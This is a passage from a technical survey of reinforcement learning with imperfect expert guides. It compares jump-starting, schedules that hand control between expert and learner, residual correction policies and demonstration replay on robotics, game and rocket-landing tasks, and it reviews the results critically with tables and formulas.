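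The problem is more serious when the guide never visits a state that the optimal policy needs. Suppose a plug fits only when upside down and the guide always carries it upright. The guide then has zero probability of visiting the upside-down states, so no finite C exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner may still discover that it should turn the plug over, but only through ordinary exploration.

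A bad guide can make learning slower than it would be without one. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a small maze. Until the schedule ends, the learner always takes over at the entrance, with fewer steps left than it would have had alone.

### Mazes and robot hands

The first experiments used simulated tasks from D4RL, a standard collection with recorded data. In some, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. In the others, a robot hand has to open a door, turn a pen or move a ball.

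The main comparison was with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that can learn from recorded attempts of mixed quality and then by trial and error. The guide was a policy that IQL had learned from the same recorded data, so both learners had the same information. Each practised for a million steps. The table gives normalised scores averaged over twenty runs, where higher is better. The maze results are for the versions with random starting points and goals.

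| Task | Recorded steps | IQL alone | Guide, in stages | Guide, random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 5.1 |
| Medium maze | 100,000 | 15.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 |
| Medium maze | 1 million | 92.4 | 93.1 | 86.3 |
| Large maze | 100,000 | 4.1 | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| Large maze | 1 million | 68.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Pen | 1,000 | 30.1 | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Pen | 100,000 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
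| Door | 10,000 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 22.3 |
| Door | 100,000 | 50.2 | 28.5 | 24.3 |

The guide helped most when data were scarce but not extremely scarce. With a million recorded steps, it added almost nothing in these mazes. With only 1,000, every method scored zero in the medium and large mazes, presumably because even the guide never got near the goal. On the door task with the full data, the guide roughly halved the score. Plain behaviour cloning scored zero in the medium and large mazes however much data it had.

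It is not clear how much of the improvement came from the guide. In the table, the guided learner started with fresh networks, while IQL alone continued with the networks it had trained on the recorded data. Uchendu and colleagues also tested the guided learner with those pre-trained networks. With 100,000 recorded steps, it scored 15.8 in the medium maze, practically the same as IQL alone, and 0.8 in the large maze, which was worse than IQL alone. So in these two mazes, with this amount of data, the guide helped only when the learner started afresh. The guide did help a pre-trained learner on the pen task with 1,000 recorded steps, where random switching scored 47.2, against 30.1 for IQL alone. The paper does not report results for a fresh learner that has the recorded data but no guide, which would show how much of the gain came simply from discarding badly trained networks.

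### Grasping from camera images

The second set of experiments used a simulated robot arm that picks objects out of bins using a camera. In the easier task, the arm got a reward for lifting any object, and in the harder one, only for lifting a particular object. The guide was a policy cloned from successful demonstrations. The learner used QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning designed for grasping.

Uchendu and colleagues compared QT-Opt with a guide to behaviour cloning, QT-Opt without a guide, and AW-Opt, which learns from demonstrations and then from practice. They put the demonstrations in QT-Opt's replay buffer when it ran without a guide, but not when it had one. Each method could practise for up to 100,000 steps. The figures are percentage success rates, averaged over three runs.

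| Object to lift | Demonstrations | Cloning | AW-Opt | QT-Opt alone | Guide, in stages | Guide, random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20 | 19 | 33 | 0 | 91 | 89 |
| Any | 200 | 23 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Particular | 20 | 5 | 44 | 29 | 54 | 53 |
| Particular | 2,000 | 30 | 42 | 15 | 52 | 57 |
| Particular | 20,000 | 48 | 55 | 27 | 55 | 56 |

The result for 20 demonstrations on the easier task is impressive, since QT-Opt learned nothing from the same demonstrations in its buffer. With 200 demonstrations, the guided learner no longer had an advantage on this task. On the harder task, AW-Opt caught up only with 20,000. Uchendu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that only the guided learner could learn from 20 demonstrations. AW-Opt reached 44 per cent on the harder task, and its results on the easier one varied so much that at least one run must have gone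 well.

Some of the guides in these experiments were very weak. One, cloned from 2,000 demonstrations, lifted the right object in only 8.4 per cent of attempts. Uchendu and colleagues also tried a guide from the easier task, which lifted some object in 90 per cent of attempts but the right one, by chance, in only 5 per cent. It was slightly less useful than the 8.4 per cent guide, but learners with either guide did much better than QT-Opt alone. We would expect this from the coverage assumption, because both guides bring the gripper to the objects, and the learner then has to find out which one to lift.

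In grasping, random switching learned more slowly at first than training in stages but finished at about the same level. Uchendu and colleagues infer that most of the benefit may come from reaching good states, in whatever order. The maze results support this view less, because with 100,000 recorded steps, training in stages scored 12 to 30 points higher than random switching in the medium and large mazes.

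None of these experiments measured damage or dangerous actions. A careful guide can make the early part of an attempt safe, but the method places no limits on the learner after the handover. In the plug task, the learner would make its first movements with the plug already at the socket, where pressing too hard breaks pins.

### Resetting a simulator to a demonstration

In a simulator, the expert doesn't have to be present. The program can load a state from a recorded demonstration and let the learner start there. Salimans and Chen (2018) used this approach in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. In that Atari game, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

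The player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to reach the first key. The learner first started one jump away from the key. Once it could make that jump, it started halfway up the ladder below the key, then before the skull, and so on back to the beginning of the game. The starting point moved back whenever at least 20 per cent of attempts scored as well as the demonstration had from the same point. On a toy problem like the combination lock, Salimans and Chen confirmed that training time grew with the square of the problem's length, compared with exponential growth for ordinary training.

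Salimans and Chen's demonstration lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points. They describe themselves as novices at the game and recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The learner was rewarded for matching or beating the demonstration's score, not for copying it. The trained policy scored 74,500, the highest published result at the time. It collected more diamonds than the demonstration and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature they had not known about.

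But the policy's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, which made it impossible to check whether other runs would give the same result. The method also failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, partly because Salimans and Chen could not find training settings that worked for the whole sequence of starting points. In November 2018, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) announced records on Pitfall as well. Their algorithm collects its starting states from its own exploration instead of a demonstration.

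Mu and Su note that resets require a fully controllable simulator and a recording of complete states, including everything that isn't visible on the screen. A physical robot can't be reset in this way, but it can run a controller until it reaches a useful state, so jump-starting could in principle work on hardware. Resets need less from the expert, because one successful recording is enough, whereas a guide has to reach useful states repeatedly from different starting positions. Resets also save the time that the guide would spend acting.

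Salimans and Chen found that the demonstration helped only if the starting point moved gradually backwards. Random switching worked much better for Uchendu and colleagues than that result would suggest. The length of the tasks may explain the difference, because in a 15-minute game very few randomly chosen starting points give the learner a task just beyond what it can already do.

### Landing a rocket

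*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a detailed simulation of a rocket from the Chinese company LandSpace. The rocket starts about 2,000 metres up, falling at roughly 300 metres per second. It has to land within 5 metres of the target in each horizontal direction and at no more than 1 metre per second, despite wind that the controller can't observe. The guide is an existing feedback controller that succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts.

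With such a weak guide, handing over later does not necessarily make the learner's task easier, because the guide may by then have put the rocket in a state from which no controller could land it. Handing over early leaves the learner with most of the exploration problem.

Jiang and colleagues also object to how the original method moves the handover. When h drops to a new value, the learner suddenly takes over at heights and speeds it has never encountered. Their learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method that discards old experience. While it fails from the new starting states, it gets no practice at the final descent, and the updates can destroy what it had learned. Random switching avoids sudden changes, but many attempts still start mid-flight until training ends. The policy therefore gets too little practice at flying the whole descent, which it must do in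 use.

To solve this, they draw h at random between zero and an upper limit, and gradually lower the limit to zero. Whenever the recent success rate is at least 30 per cent, the limit falls by 1/1,500 of its original value. Each reduction therefore barely changes the starting states, and by the end the learner always flies the whole descent. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a robotics text, similarly recommends that any schedule of increasing difficulty keep some earlier cases in the mix, and that the final training conditions be checked against those in which the robot will work.

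Over three runs, PPO without a guide failed to learn. PPO with random switching improved at first and then levelled off, while the version with the shrinking limit reached a high success rate. This is good evidence that the limit should shrink. There is no comparable evidence that stages disrupt learning, because Jiang and colleagues left the staged version out of the experiment, arguing that it doesn't suit on-policy methods.

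The final policy landed successfully in 97.4 per cent of a million simulated attempts. It came from a second round of training, in which the first round's policy served as the guide and the learner also had to avoid abrupt control movements. Jiang and colleagues also helped the learner by giving partial rewards for landing near the target and ending attempts early when the rocket could no longer brake in time, so the guide alone does not explain the rise from 8 to 97 per cent. The tests included a real onboard processor connected to a simulated rocket, but no flights. A few landings still went badly wrong because the rocket became unstable, and Jiang and colleagues name safety constraints as future work.

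### Hints that fade away

More recent work also makes the expert's help temporary but changes what the expert provides. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives a language model worked examples with a probability that falls steadily to zero.

*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model as the expert, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models have broad knowledge of tasks but are too slow and imprecise for fine control, so the expert never moves the arm during training. It suggests movements for at most a fifth of the steps, and an extra term in the loss rewards the learner for moving in the same direction, while the learner sets the distance. The suggestions become rarer as the learner's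 reward improves, then stop permanently.

Across nine versions of simulated tasks, this learner reached an average success rate of 78 per cent within a fixed amount of practice, compared with 34 per cent for PPO alone. PPO alone did slightly better on two of the nine. Weak experts again helped, and even models that succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts sped up learning. On a real arm, with no further training, the learned policy picked up and placed an object in 80 per cent of 20 trials, twice the rate of the best model it had learned from. It set a peg upright in only 20 per cent of trials. Moroncelli and colleagues did not compare their method with a guide that acts first and then hands over, so it remains unclear whether suggestions work better.

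## Sharing control with an imperfect expert

In jump-starting, the expert hands control to the learner once in each attempt, which works well when the expert reliably reaches useful states from the start. Many experts are less consistent. A controller might carry a plug well but make mistakes near the socket, or fail one attempt in three for unknown reasons. The designer then has to decide how much of the training the expert should control and when it should stop.

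### Schedules set in advance

The simplest answer is a timetable. Let λ be the expert share, the fraction of training in which the expert acts. A linear schedule sets

λ(t) = max(0, 1 − t/T)

where t is the number of steps so far and T is the step at which the expert leaves. With T = 2.5 million, the expert still controls 60 per cent of the training after a million steps. The designer has to choose T before knowing how quickly the learner will improve. If T is too small, the learner loses the expert before it can reach any reward. If T is too large, much of the practice goes to an expert that the learner could already beat.

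A bad schedule for reducing an expert's influence can be worse than having no expert. Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, trained learners on simulated control tasks with a guide that was useful in only part of the state space. One method they tested rewards the policy for staying close to the guide, with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor every 50,000 steps. With a suitable starting weight and decay rate, the learner quickly found a nearly optimal policy. With other settings, the guidance did harm and could keep the learner from finding a good policy at all. Daoudi and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which schedule will work.

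### Letting a critic choose

A learner with a critic can already compare actions, so it could decide at each step whom to follow. *AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) does this with several experts. Every expert and the learner propose an action, the critic scores the proposals, and the robot normally carries out the one with the highest score. Because these scores are unreliable early in training, the method uses a different, randomly thinned copy of the critic's network each time. Where data are scarce, the copies disagree, so the method tries different experts. As data accumulate, the copies agree more and the choice becomes more consistent.

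Experts can also interfere with each other. If one controller approaches the socket from the left and another from the right, switching between them at every step leaves the plug hovering in the middle. The method therefore stays with the expert that acted last unless the critic's estimates make it sufficiently likely that switching would be an improvement. The required probability falls the longer the same expert has been acting.

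Kurenkov and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that has to pick up a cube and place it on a target, using hand-written experts with random noise added to their movements. In one experiment, the only expert knew how to pick up the cube but not where to put it. The learner worked out the placing by itself and performed almost as well as a noisy expert that could do the whole task, while none of the comparison methods learned the task. Adding one, two or four experts that acted at random made the results worse, but the learner still benefited somewhat from the useful ones. Learners trained with noisy experts did better than those trained with precise ones, probably because the noisy experts' mistakes made the data more varied.

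Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, use experts to judge states instead of actions. Their method, MAMBA, estimates a value function Vᵏ for each expert k. The best of these values serves as a baseline:

f(s) = max over k of Vᵏ(s)

The learner then favours actions for which r + f(s′) is larger than f(s). Suppose expert A succeeds from the starting position 30 per cent of the time and expert B 20 per cent, so f = 0.3. Once the plug is directly above the socket, B succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so f = 0.9. An action that brings the plug above the socket has an advantage of 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, even if the learner has never inserted a plug. The learner can combine A's strengths with B's, so neither expert needs to be good at the whole task.

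Cheng and colleagues prove that the learner's return will be at least the average of f over the starting states, minus terms for errors in the value estimates, slow learning and the limits of the policy network. To estimate the values, the learner acts up to a random step, then a randomly chosen expert finishes the attempt. In four simulated tasks, the researchers used networks they had stopped training early as experts, and some were very poor. In the cart-and-pole balancing task, the best expert scored 87 and the worst scored 9. Adding experts that were strictly worse than the best one still tended to speed up learning. The benefit shrank in the more complex tasks, where the learner had to learn another value function for each added expert from the same amount of practice.

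MAMBA is weak in states where every expert is bad, because its baseline there is only the best of a poor set. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, solve this by adding the learner to the list of experts. When choosing which policy to run from a given state, their algorithm adds a margin of error to each expert's estimated value and subtracts one from the learner's, so it chooses the learner only when the learner is clearly better. If an expert's value is 0.5 ± 0.2 and the learner's is 0.75 ± 0.1, the algorithm compares 0.7 with 0.65 and still runs the expert.

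With three partly trained experts per task, this algorithm achieved the highest return on all eight tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. On the cart-and-pole task, it scored 645 with all three experts and less than 600 with any one of them alone. Taking uncertainty into account improved results by 40 per cent overall.

Unlike preset schedules, these methods can use an expert that is good in only a few states. But they depend on learned value estimates, which are least accurate at the start of training, when the learner most needs help. MAMBA and Liu and colleagues' algorithm also need a separate value estimate for each expert.

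### A coin toss for each block

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single expert share λ for all states, as a timetable does, but adjusts it during training according to how well the expert and the learner are doing.

The method divides each attempt into blocks of k steps. At the start of each block, the expert is given control with probability λ, and otherwise the learner is. Whoever gets control keeps it for the whole block. With k = 100, an attempt of 1,000 steps has ten blocks. λ starts at 0.5, so the expert controls about five of them at first. λ is capped at 0.7 so that the learner continues to get some practice.

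Each block receives a score, an estimate of its advantage:

Â = R + ΓV(s′) − V(s)

R is the discounted reward during the block, s and s′ are the states at its start and end, and V is the critic's estimate. Γ = γᵏ is the discount for a whole block, about 0.61 with γ = 0.995 and k = 100. If the expert earns no reward in a block but leaves the robot in a promising state, the expert still gets credit through V(s′).

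Let a_E(s) be the average advantage of an expert block that starts in state s, and a_L(s) that of a learner block. Affinita and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected return J with respect to the expert share is

∂J/∂λ = Σⱼ Γʲ E[a_E(sⱼ) − a_L(sⱼ)]

where sⱼ is the state at the start of block j. If expert blocks earn more than learner blocks, raising λ raises the return, and if they earn less, lowering λ does. The proof relies on the coin ignoring the state. Expert blocks and learner blocks therefore start from the same mix of states, and a difference in their average results must come from who was acting. If the expert acted only on the easy stretches, it would look better than it was.

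The program can estimate the gap between the two averages by taking a single average over all the blocks. It first multiplies the advantage of each expert block by 1/λ and that of each learner block by −1/(1 − λ). The expert plays a fraction λ of the blocks and the learner plays the rest, so these factors cancel the fractions and the average equals the gap. The calculation doesn't use the expert's action probabilities, so the expert can be any program that returns an action.

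The blocks are needed because the outcome of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow, which may come from either policy. Affinita and colleagues measured how clearly the gap stood out from the noise for different block lengths. With single steps, this measure was close to zero or even negative. Longer blocks made the gap clearer on every task, but fewer of them fit into a fixed amount of practice. Blocks of about 75 to 300 steps were the best compromise.

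### Charging for the expert's help

If the return were the only objective, the expert might never be phased out, because once the learner has caught up, the gap is zero and λ stops changing. Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, cσ, from the gradient, where σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages in the current batch and c is a constant they set to 0.3. Because the penalty scales with σ, it does not have to be adjusted for tasks with larger or smaller rewards.

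Suppose λ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so the penalty is 0.15. Expert blocks have an average advantage of 0.4 and learner blocks 0.1. The weighted values are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and −0.1/0.5 = −0.2, which average to 0.3, the difference between the two average advantages. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.15. With the step size of 0.03 used in the experiments, λ rises to 0.5045.

Now suppose the learner improves until its blocks average 0.35. The gap is only 0.05, and subtracting the price gives −0.10, so λ falls from 0.5 to 0.497. The expert loses control even though its blocks are still slightly better. (Both advantages are positive here because the critic underestimates the starting states. With an exact critic, they would average out to zero over the coin toss. An error in V(s) shifts both by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap.)

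The policy gradient uses only the learner's own blocks, so the method also trains the learner to copy the expert's actions in the expert's blocks. Many of the expert's blocks start from states that the learner's own actions led to, so the learner sees how the expert continues from there, much as in DAgger. The copying decreases as the expert share shrinks, and at λ = 0 training becomes ordinary PPO.

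This simplicity has some drawbacks. The expert share is the same in every state, so the method cannot keep a controller for carrying the plug while dropping it for insertion. A controller removed too early also cannot return, because once the expert share reaches zero, there are no expert blocks left to compare. And as long as the expert shares control, the learner trains on attempts in which the expert may soon take over, so it might learn to leave the plug in a position from which only the expert can insert it.

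### The comparison on 34 tasks

Affinita and colleagues tested the method on 25 simulated control tasks from DMControl, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk, and nine grid-world puzzles from MiniGrid. Each method got 20 million steps per task, with five runs. The experts for the control tasks were learned policies that reached about 60 per cent of the best final return on average. For the puzzles, the expert was a search program with added noise, which reached about 70 per cent of the maximum.

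Every competing method used the same PPO learner. One cloned the expert before training with PPO, one followed a linear schedule for λ, another used jump-starting, and kickstarting penalised the learner for deviating from the expert. The table shows the median number of steps each method needed to reach 75 per cent of the best final return on a task, and its average final return as a fraction of the best.

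| Method | Control: steps (millions) | Control: return | Puzzles: steps (millions) | Puzzles: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned expert share | 4.8 | 0.957 | 7.8 | 0.960 |
| Jump-starting | 5.6 | 0.908 | 7.9 | 0.835 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.1 | 0.901 | 4.3 | 0.649 |
| Linear schedule, T = 2.5 million | 6.2 | 0.829 | 9.1 | 0.906 |
| Kickstarting | 9.1 | 0.794 | 16.7 | 0.775 |
| PPO without an expert | 10.1 | 0.784 | not reached | 0.336 |

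The learned share was fastest on 16 of the 25 control tasks, and its median speed-up over PPO was 2.55 times. Its advantage over jump-starting was smaller. In the puzzles it was practically no faster than jump-starting, but it finished with better policies.

Jump-starting was the fastest method on five of the other control tasks and cloning on four. The learned share fell furthest behind on the walking humanoid, where it needed 14.4 million steps and finished with a return of 768, while jump-starting needed 9.1 million and reached 950. On three tasks, including a running robot called Cheetah, even PPO without an expert reached the 75 per cent mark sooner than the learned share. Cloning was fastest on five of the nine puzzles, but it failed almost completely on three of the others. On a puzzle that requires crossing lava, the learned share never reached the mark within the budget and finished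 at 0.42, against 0.64 for the best schedule. The expert for that puzzle was the weakest of the nine, with a return of 0.15.

Affinita and colleagues claim that the expert's flaws do not limit the final policy. That holds for most tasks, but on three the learner ended up worse than its expert. On the pole swing-up task, the expert scored 693, the learner 661 and PPO alone 754. The other two were an easy reaching task and a puzzle with a randomly placed key and door.

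Fixed schedules can perform much worse than a learned share. On the humanoid stand-up task, all three schedules ended with a return of about 35, while PPO without an expert reached 936 and the learned share reached 993. On the largest of the key-finding puzzles, a schedule of 1 million steps gave a return of zero, one of 5 million gave 0.77, and the learned share gave 0.90. However, the schedules started with the expert in full control, while the learned share started at one half, so part of the difference may come from the starting value. A schedule that also started at one half would have been a better comparison.

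The penalty for using the expert mattered a great deal. Without it, λ stayed above zero until the end on 13 of the 25 control tasks, even after the learner had matched the expert. The learner stopped using the expert after 17.4 million steps on average with no penalty, and after 0.6 million with a penalty ten times the usual one, which was too early to get the full benefit. Copying mattered most on the three humanoid tasks, where the learner's return stayed near zero throughout if the copying weight was 0 or 0.01 instead of 0.1. With a weight of 1, the learner stayed close to the expert's level on a finger-spinning task. The puzzles used a weight of 1 and shorter blocks of 30 steps, so the method needed some adjustment between the two collections of tasks.

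### Experts with a wrong model

In the main comparison, both the task and the quality of the expert varied. To separate their effects, Affinita and colleagues used a single task, swinging up a pole on a cart with a sparse reward, and made the expert progressively worse. The expert was a controller that plans ahead using a model of the cart and pole. They set both masses in that model below their true values, by up to 90 per cent.

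With the exact model, the expert share reached zero after 9.8 million steps. With the worst model it took only 2.2 million, and the models in between followed the expected order. The learner reached a normalised return of about 0.7 in every case except the worst, where it scored lower but still beat PPO alone. All runs used the same settings. This is the best evidence in the paper that λ responds to the quality of the expert.

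In an even harder test, the expert never succeeds. A point has to cross a frozen lake of 36 by 36 cells, a third of which are holes. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the goal. Five walls with staggered doorways force a route of 123 cells with 25 turns. The ice is slippery, so 30 per cent of the time the acceleration acts at a right angle to the intended direction.

The expert finds the shortest path on the grid and steers along it without allowing for the ice. The path runs beside holes, so the expert always falls into one before reaching the goal. PPO alone never reached the goal either, nor did a learner that first cloned the expert. Kickstarting succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, jump-starting in 28 per cent, and the learner with the adjustable share of control in 98.5 per cent.

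The expert followed the right route but steered badly. Jump-starting also makes use of the expert's route, but it hands over control only once, so a guide that falls into a hole halfway cannot show the learner the second half. With alternating blocks, the learner can steer around the hole and the expert can then resume. The penalty for using the expert is proportional to the spread of the advantages, which stays close to zero until one of them reaches the goal. This is probably why the penalty did not end the expert's use early. Every test used the same map, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learner could cross a different lake.

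The paper is a recent preprint, and other groups have had little chance to repeat its experiments. It describes Liu and colleagues' algorithm as the closest to its own setting but doesn't include it, MAMBA or AC-Teach in the comparison. Such a comparison would be particularly useful with an expert that is good in one part of a task and harmful in another, where a single λ should be at a disadvantage. All the tasks were simulated, and the authors did not count damage or dangerous actions. Tests on a physical robot would also help, though five runs of 20 million steps would not be feasible there.

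### Adding a correction to the controller

All the methods so far aim for a learner that can eventually act alone. Residual learning keeps the controller permanently and trains a network to correct it. In the formulation of Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, the executed action is

a = π(s) + f(s)

where π is the existing controller and f is the learned correction, or residual. From the learner's point of view, the controller is part of the environment. It adds its own command to whatever the learner chooses, and the world responds to the sum. Any reinforcement learning method for continuous actions can therefore train f, and the controller can be any program.

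In one of Silver and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm has to push a block to a target, using a controller written for a surface with a friction coefficient of 1.0. When they reduced the coefficient to 0.18, the controller pushed the block off the table. If the controller commands a movement of 10 mm where 4 mm would be right, for example, the learner only has to discover a correction of −6 mm, and the arm is already at the block when the search begins. After a million steps, the corrected controller pushed the block to the target, while a learner without the controller had not even learned to touch the block.

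Silver and colleagues initialise the last layer of the correction network to zero, so that training begins with exactly the controller's behaviour. This alone does not protect a good controller, because an untrained critic could push the correction in a bad direction, as in Uchendu and colleagues' experiment with a copied policy. Silver and colleagues therefore train only the critic at first, until its error falls below a threshold.

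They report large improvements on the initial controllers in six simulated tasks, with far less data than learning from scratch. In the hardest task, the arm had to drag objects to a target with a hook. A hand-written program did this perfectly with a cube on a flat table, but it often failed when the researchers used 100 different objects, including bowls and teddy bears, and added bumps to the table that the robot could not perceive. With the learned correction, the robot could do this version too. At about the same time, Johannink and colleagues tried the idea on real robots that had to insert blocks, a task similar to the plug and socket.

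If the controller is nearly right, the residual is a small adjustment. If the controller is poor, its commands still act as hints about where to explore, but the learner has to cancel every bad command before it can do something better. A residual with the same range as the controller's commands can stop a full-speed movement in the wrong direction but cannot reverse it.

### Limiting the correction

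Daoudi and colleagues deliberately restrict the correction and apply it only where the controller is known to be useful. The designer supplies a confidence value for every state. Where it is high enough, the executed action is

a = a_G + βξ, with ξ between −Φ and Φ

Here a_G is the guide's action, ξ is the learned correction, Φ is the correction's maximum size, and β is a weight that can grow during training. With a_G = 0.5, Φ = 0.2 and β = 1, the action stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Everywhere else, the learner acts on its own.

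They compared this design with three others on six simulated tasks. The figures are average returns over all of training, as a fraction of the best return any method reached, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise them.

| Method | Ball in cup | Point-Mass | Cart and pole with forbidden states | Mean of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Guide always acts where confident | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
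| Reward for staying close to the guide | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Guide plus limited correction | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The limited correction did at least as well as the alternatives on every task, although on Point-Mass it did no better than using no guide. Letting the guide act unchanged was worse than no guide on that task, because the learner could never correct the guide's mistakes. The limited correction was also much less sensitive to Φ than the close-to-the-guide method was to its schedule. In three of the six tasks, the guide was an emergency procedure that steered away from forbidden states, and with a small enough Φ, the learner never entered them during training.

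The main assumption is that somebody knows where the guide can be trusted. Daoudi and colleagues supplied this information for simple tasks and acknowledge that it could be hard to obtain for complex ones.

### Weighting by uncertainty

In Bayesian controller fusion, which Rana and colleagues published in 2023, the weight of each side comes from its uncertainty. Suppose the controller and the learner each propose a normal distribution over actions, with means a_C and a_L and standard deviations σ_C and σ_L. The standard way to combine them is to multiply the two distributions, which gives a new one with the mean

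a = (a_C/σ_C² + a_L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_C² + 1/σ_L²)

In the slippery block example, the controller proposes 10 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the learner proposes the correct 4 mm but still has a standard deviation of 4 mm. The combined movement is 8.8 mm, closer to the controller's proposal. When the learner's standard deviation has fallen to 1 mm, the combined movement is 5.2 mm. Control passes gradually to the learner, and can pass back to the controller in states the learner has rarely visited.

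The example also shows that fusion lets a confidently wrong controller keep pulling the result away from the right answer, even though the learner's answer is right in both cases. A residual, by contrast, can remove such an error completely. Fusion also needs realistic uncertainties, because a network that is overconfident in unfamiliar states would take control where the controller should have kept it.

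### Living with the controller afterwards

More recent work applies the residual idea to other kinds of base policy. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the base is a network cloned from demonstrations and then frozen. The correction network receives the base's proposed action and the visual features the base learned during cloning, so it doesn't have to learn its own features from scratch. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) replaces the controller with a person, whose commands the network corrects.

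When a base policy chooses its actions at random, the same correction can produce different movements. If the policy outputs 10 mm on one occasion and 6 mm on another, a correction of −2 mm results in movements of 8 mm and 4 mm. A critic that receives only the correction has to treat these movements as the same action. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) therefore trains the critic on the sum of the base action and the correction, which is the movement the robot makes.

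*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a model predictive controller for robot locomotion. Such a controller uses a model of the robot to plan a short time ahead, carries out the start of the plan, then replans. For drone flight, Romero and colleagues (2026) build this kind of planning into the policy itself as an optimisation layer.

In all these designs, the finished system still needs its controller. A residual policy has to run the controller at every step, whereas a learner that no longer needs its expert runs only its own network. If the controller is a planner, running it can take up most of the computation. The robot must also keep any sensors that only the controller uses. The learned correction also fits only the controller it was trained with. If an engineer later changes the block-pushing program to command 5 mm instead of 10, the learned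 correction of −6 mm will move the arm backwards by 1 mm.

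## Adding demonstrations to the data and the loss

Most of the methods so far need an expert that can act while the learner trains. Recorded demonstrations are often easier to get, because a person can record a hundred plug insertions in a quarter of an hour and then leave. Training can use these recordings in the replay buffer, the loss, or both.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An off-policy method can add recorded demonstrations directly to its replay buffer if they include rewards. This solves much of the sparse-reward problem, because the buffer contains successes from the start and the critic can propagate value backwards along the expert's path.

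*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) tested this on four simulated insertion tasks and one real one. The learner used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy actor-critic method for continuous movements. A person guided a robot arm by hand through 100 insertions per task, and the learner kept these recordings in its buffer permanently.

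An ordinary update looks one step ahead, so the reward at the end of a 25-step demonstration needs at least 25 updates to affect the value of the first state. Vecerik and colleagues added updates that look n steps ahead:

Rₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, π(sₙ))

With n = 10, three updates can be enough. But Rₙ contains rewards from the recorded actions, so it is accurate only if the learner would act similarly.

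The share of demonstrations in each batch varied because the program drew a transition more often if the critic had predicted it badly. Demonstrations also got a constant bonus to their sampling priority.

With a reward only for success, the learner did nearly as well as with a carefully designed reward for progress. It beat DDPG without demonstrations even when DDPG had the designed reward, and it usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. In the simulated task of inserting a plastic clip, a single demonstration was enough. In two runs with a real clip and arm, it also learned faster than DDPG with the designed reward. It came out ahead even on a hard-drive task where the demonstrations were relatively poor.

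### Half of every batch

If the program draws from the buffer at random, demonstrations soon make up only a small share of each batch. A hundred demonstrations of 25 steps make 2,500 transitions. Once the learner has added 97,500 of its own, a random batch of 256 contains about six from the demonstrations.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) fixes the share of recordings in each batch at one half. Its method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), keeps the recordings in a separate buffer and draws 128 of the batch's 256 transitions from it. RLPD has no imitation term in its loss and no training phase before practice begins.

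Half-and-half sampling can fail badly on its own because the demonstrations cover only a few of the possible actions. As with a policy copied from a guide, the learner can drift towards an untried action whose value the critic overestimates. That overestimate is then used to update the value of the preceding state, so the error spreads and can keep growing.

RLPD limits it with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic's network. If the last hidden layer has a length of at most 1, then

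|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

where w is the vector of weights that turns this layer into the estimate. The critic can still overrate an untried action, but only up to this limit. The method also trains ten critics and makes several updates per step of practice.

Ball and colleagues tested how much layer normalisation matters on three robot-hand tasks, using only the 22 human demonstrations from a collection of 500 recordings. RLPD still beat the best earlier method, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks.

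Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results, and on the door-opening task it scored 2.5 times as high. It also effectively solved all six versions of the ant maze. Uchendu and colleagues tested jump-starting on the same family of tasks, but Ball and colleagues did not compare the two methods. The exact share of recordings in each batch had little effect. A share of one quarter gave a slightly better final policy on one walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent where rewards were sparse.

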